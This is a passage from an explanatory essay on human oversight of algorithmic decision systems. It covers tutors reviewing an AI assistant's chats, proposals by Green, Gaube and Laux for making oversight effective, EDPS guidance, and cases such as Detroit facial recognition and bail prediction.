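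Reviewers may not care about the work even when they have enough time for it. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed had to review only five of the AI assistant's conversations a week and mostly found the workload manageable. They still called the task boring and "like a chore", and it came up less and less in their weekly meetings. The researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read and share interesting ones with each other. The tutors liked both features but remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything.

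A study of eight people on one course can't establish how common this is, and it measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught. But it is plausible that people stop looking for mistakes if nobody acts on the ones they report. The lecturer would have had to use the feedback regularly and tell the tutors what had changed, because better software can't solve that problem.

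Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate three jobs in human oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI's report protects one patient. Someone else has to review many such corrections and retrain or redesign the system, and a third person has to check that the hospital follows the rules. If a hospital fills only the first job, the radiologist will keep correcting the same mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight becomes an illusion when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which signatures alone cannot show.

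### Making the agency prove that review works

Green would make the agency, and not its reviewers, responsible for showing that oversight works. Before using a program for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a written justification. It would first have to show that the program doesn't cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights. Then it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the program is, which leads to different roles for people:

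| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy program | Mainly people, with the program used only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| More trustworthy program | Mainly or only the program | Mainly people, with the program used only where research shows that it helps |

If people and the program are to work together, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use it. The agency could adopt the program only if the results were good. It would then have to keep monitoring what staff did, since behaviour can change, as it did when Kentucky judges returned to their old bail habits.

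Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal addresses a real gap, since Green found no policy in 2022 that required an agency to test people and program together before relying on them. Such a test might have shown Poland's ministry that counsellors would rarely change a profile. But requiring tests would also delay good programs, leaving people with existing decisions that may be worse, and laboratory results may not hold in the office. Green admits that getting the public to participate properly is an unsolved problem, and a council may approve a bad program because it saves money.

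The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from a similar suspicion. His proposal for "institutionalised distrust", as summarised by the EDPS, is modelled on the way democracies limit the power of officials they can't simply trust. Organisations would have to justify using a program. Supervisors would decide in groups, and would serve limited terms or rotate so that they didn't grow too close to the people they supervise. Each body would have a narrow mandate, and people affected could go to court. Organisations would also have to disclose whether their human oversight is real or symbolic, and publish the results of testing it.

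Publishing test results would probably change the most, because few operators now publish even an override rate. Rotation has a clearer drawback, because a supervisor may have to leave just as she has learned where the program goes wrong. The EDPS adds that the scheme may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, since a group of supervisors can share a prejudice. Laux himself says the scheme wouldn't guarantee risk-free systems.

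Under a simpler test in the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into use. This makes sense as long as staff are free to intervene. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch a bad system can make it look good by discouraging overrides.

### If nobody can check the answer

Some critics argue that if no reviewer can tell whether a program is right, nobody should automate the decision at all. The EDPS takes this view of emotion recognition in recruitment, which it thinks organisations should reject outright rather than supervise. A recruiter who reads that a candidate's face showed little enthusiasm has nothing to check that against, so giving her an override button would mainly make the system look respectable.

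Green makes a related argument about facial recognition in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers. Green would ban the technology even if it became accurate, because accuracy would make it easier to watch people who have done nothing wrong.

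The argument is weaker for programs that nobody can check case by case but that researchers can check in bulk. A judge can't verify a prediction that a particular defendant will return to court, but a court can release thousands of defendants and compare the predictions with who comes back. Researchers used records of this kind to find that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A ban on decisions that no reviewer can check would have left those predictions to the judges, whose hunches about individual defendants nobody can verify either.

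Bulk checks also have gaps. They leave out defendants who stay in jail, and a program can be accurate on average while scoring some people wrongly. Those people need a way to challenge their scores with facts the program didn't have.

Green's distinction between prediction and discretion offers a partial solution. He thinks programs may suit pure prediction problems, but not decisions that weigh a prediction against other things. A program might predict how likely a defendant is to miss his court date, but deciding whether a 20% risk justifies jailing him means weighing that risk against keeping him from his job and his children. A judge who makes only that decision is no longer checking the program's arithmetic, though she still has to trust the 20% estimate.
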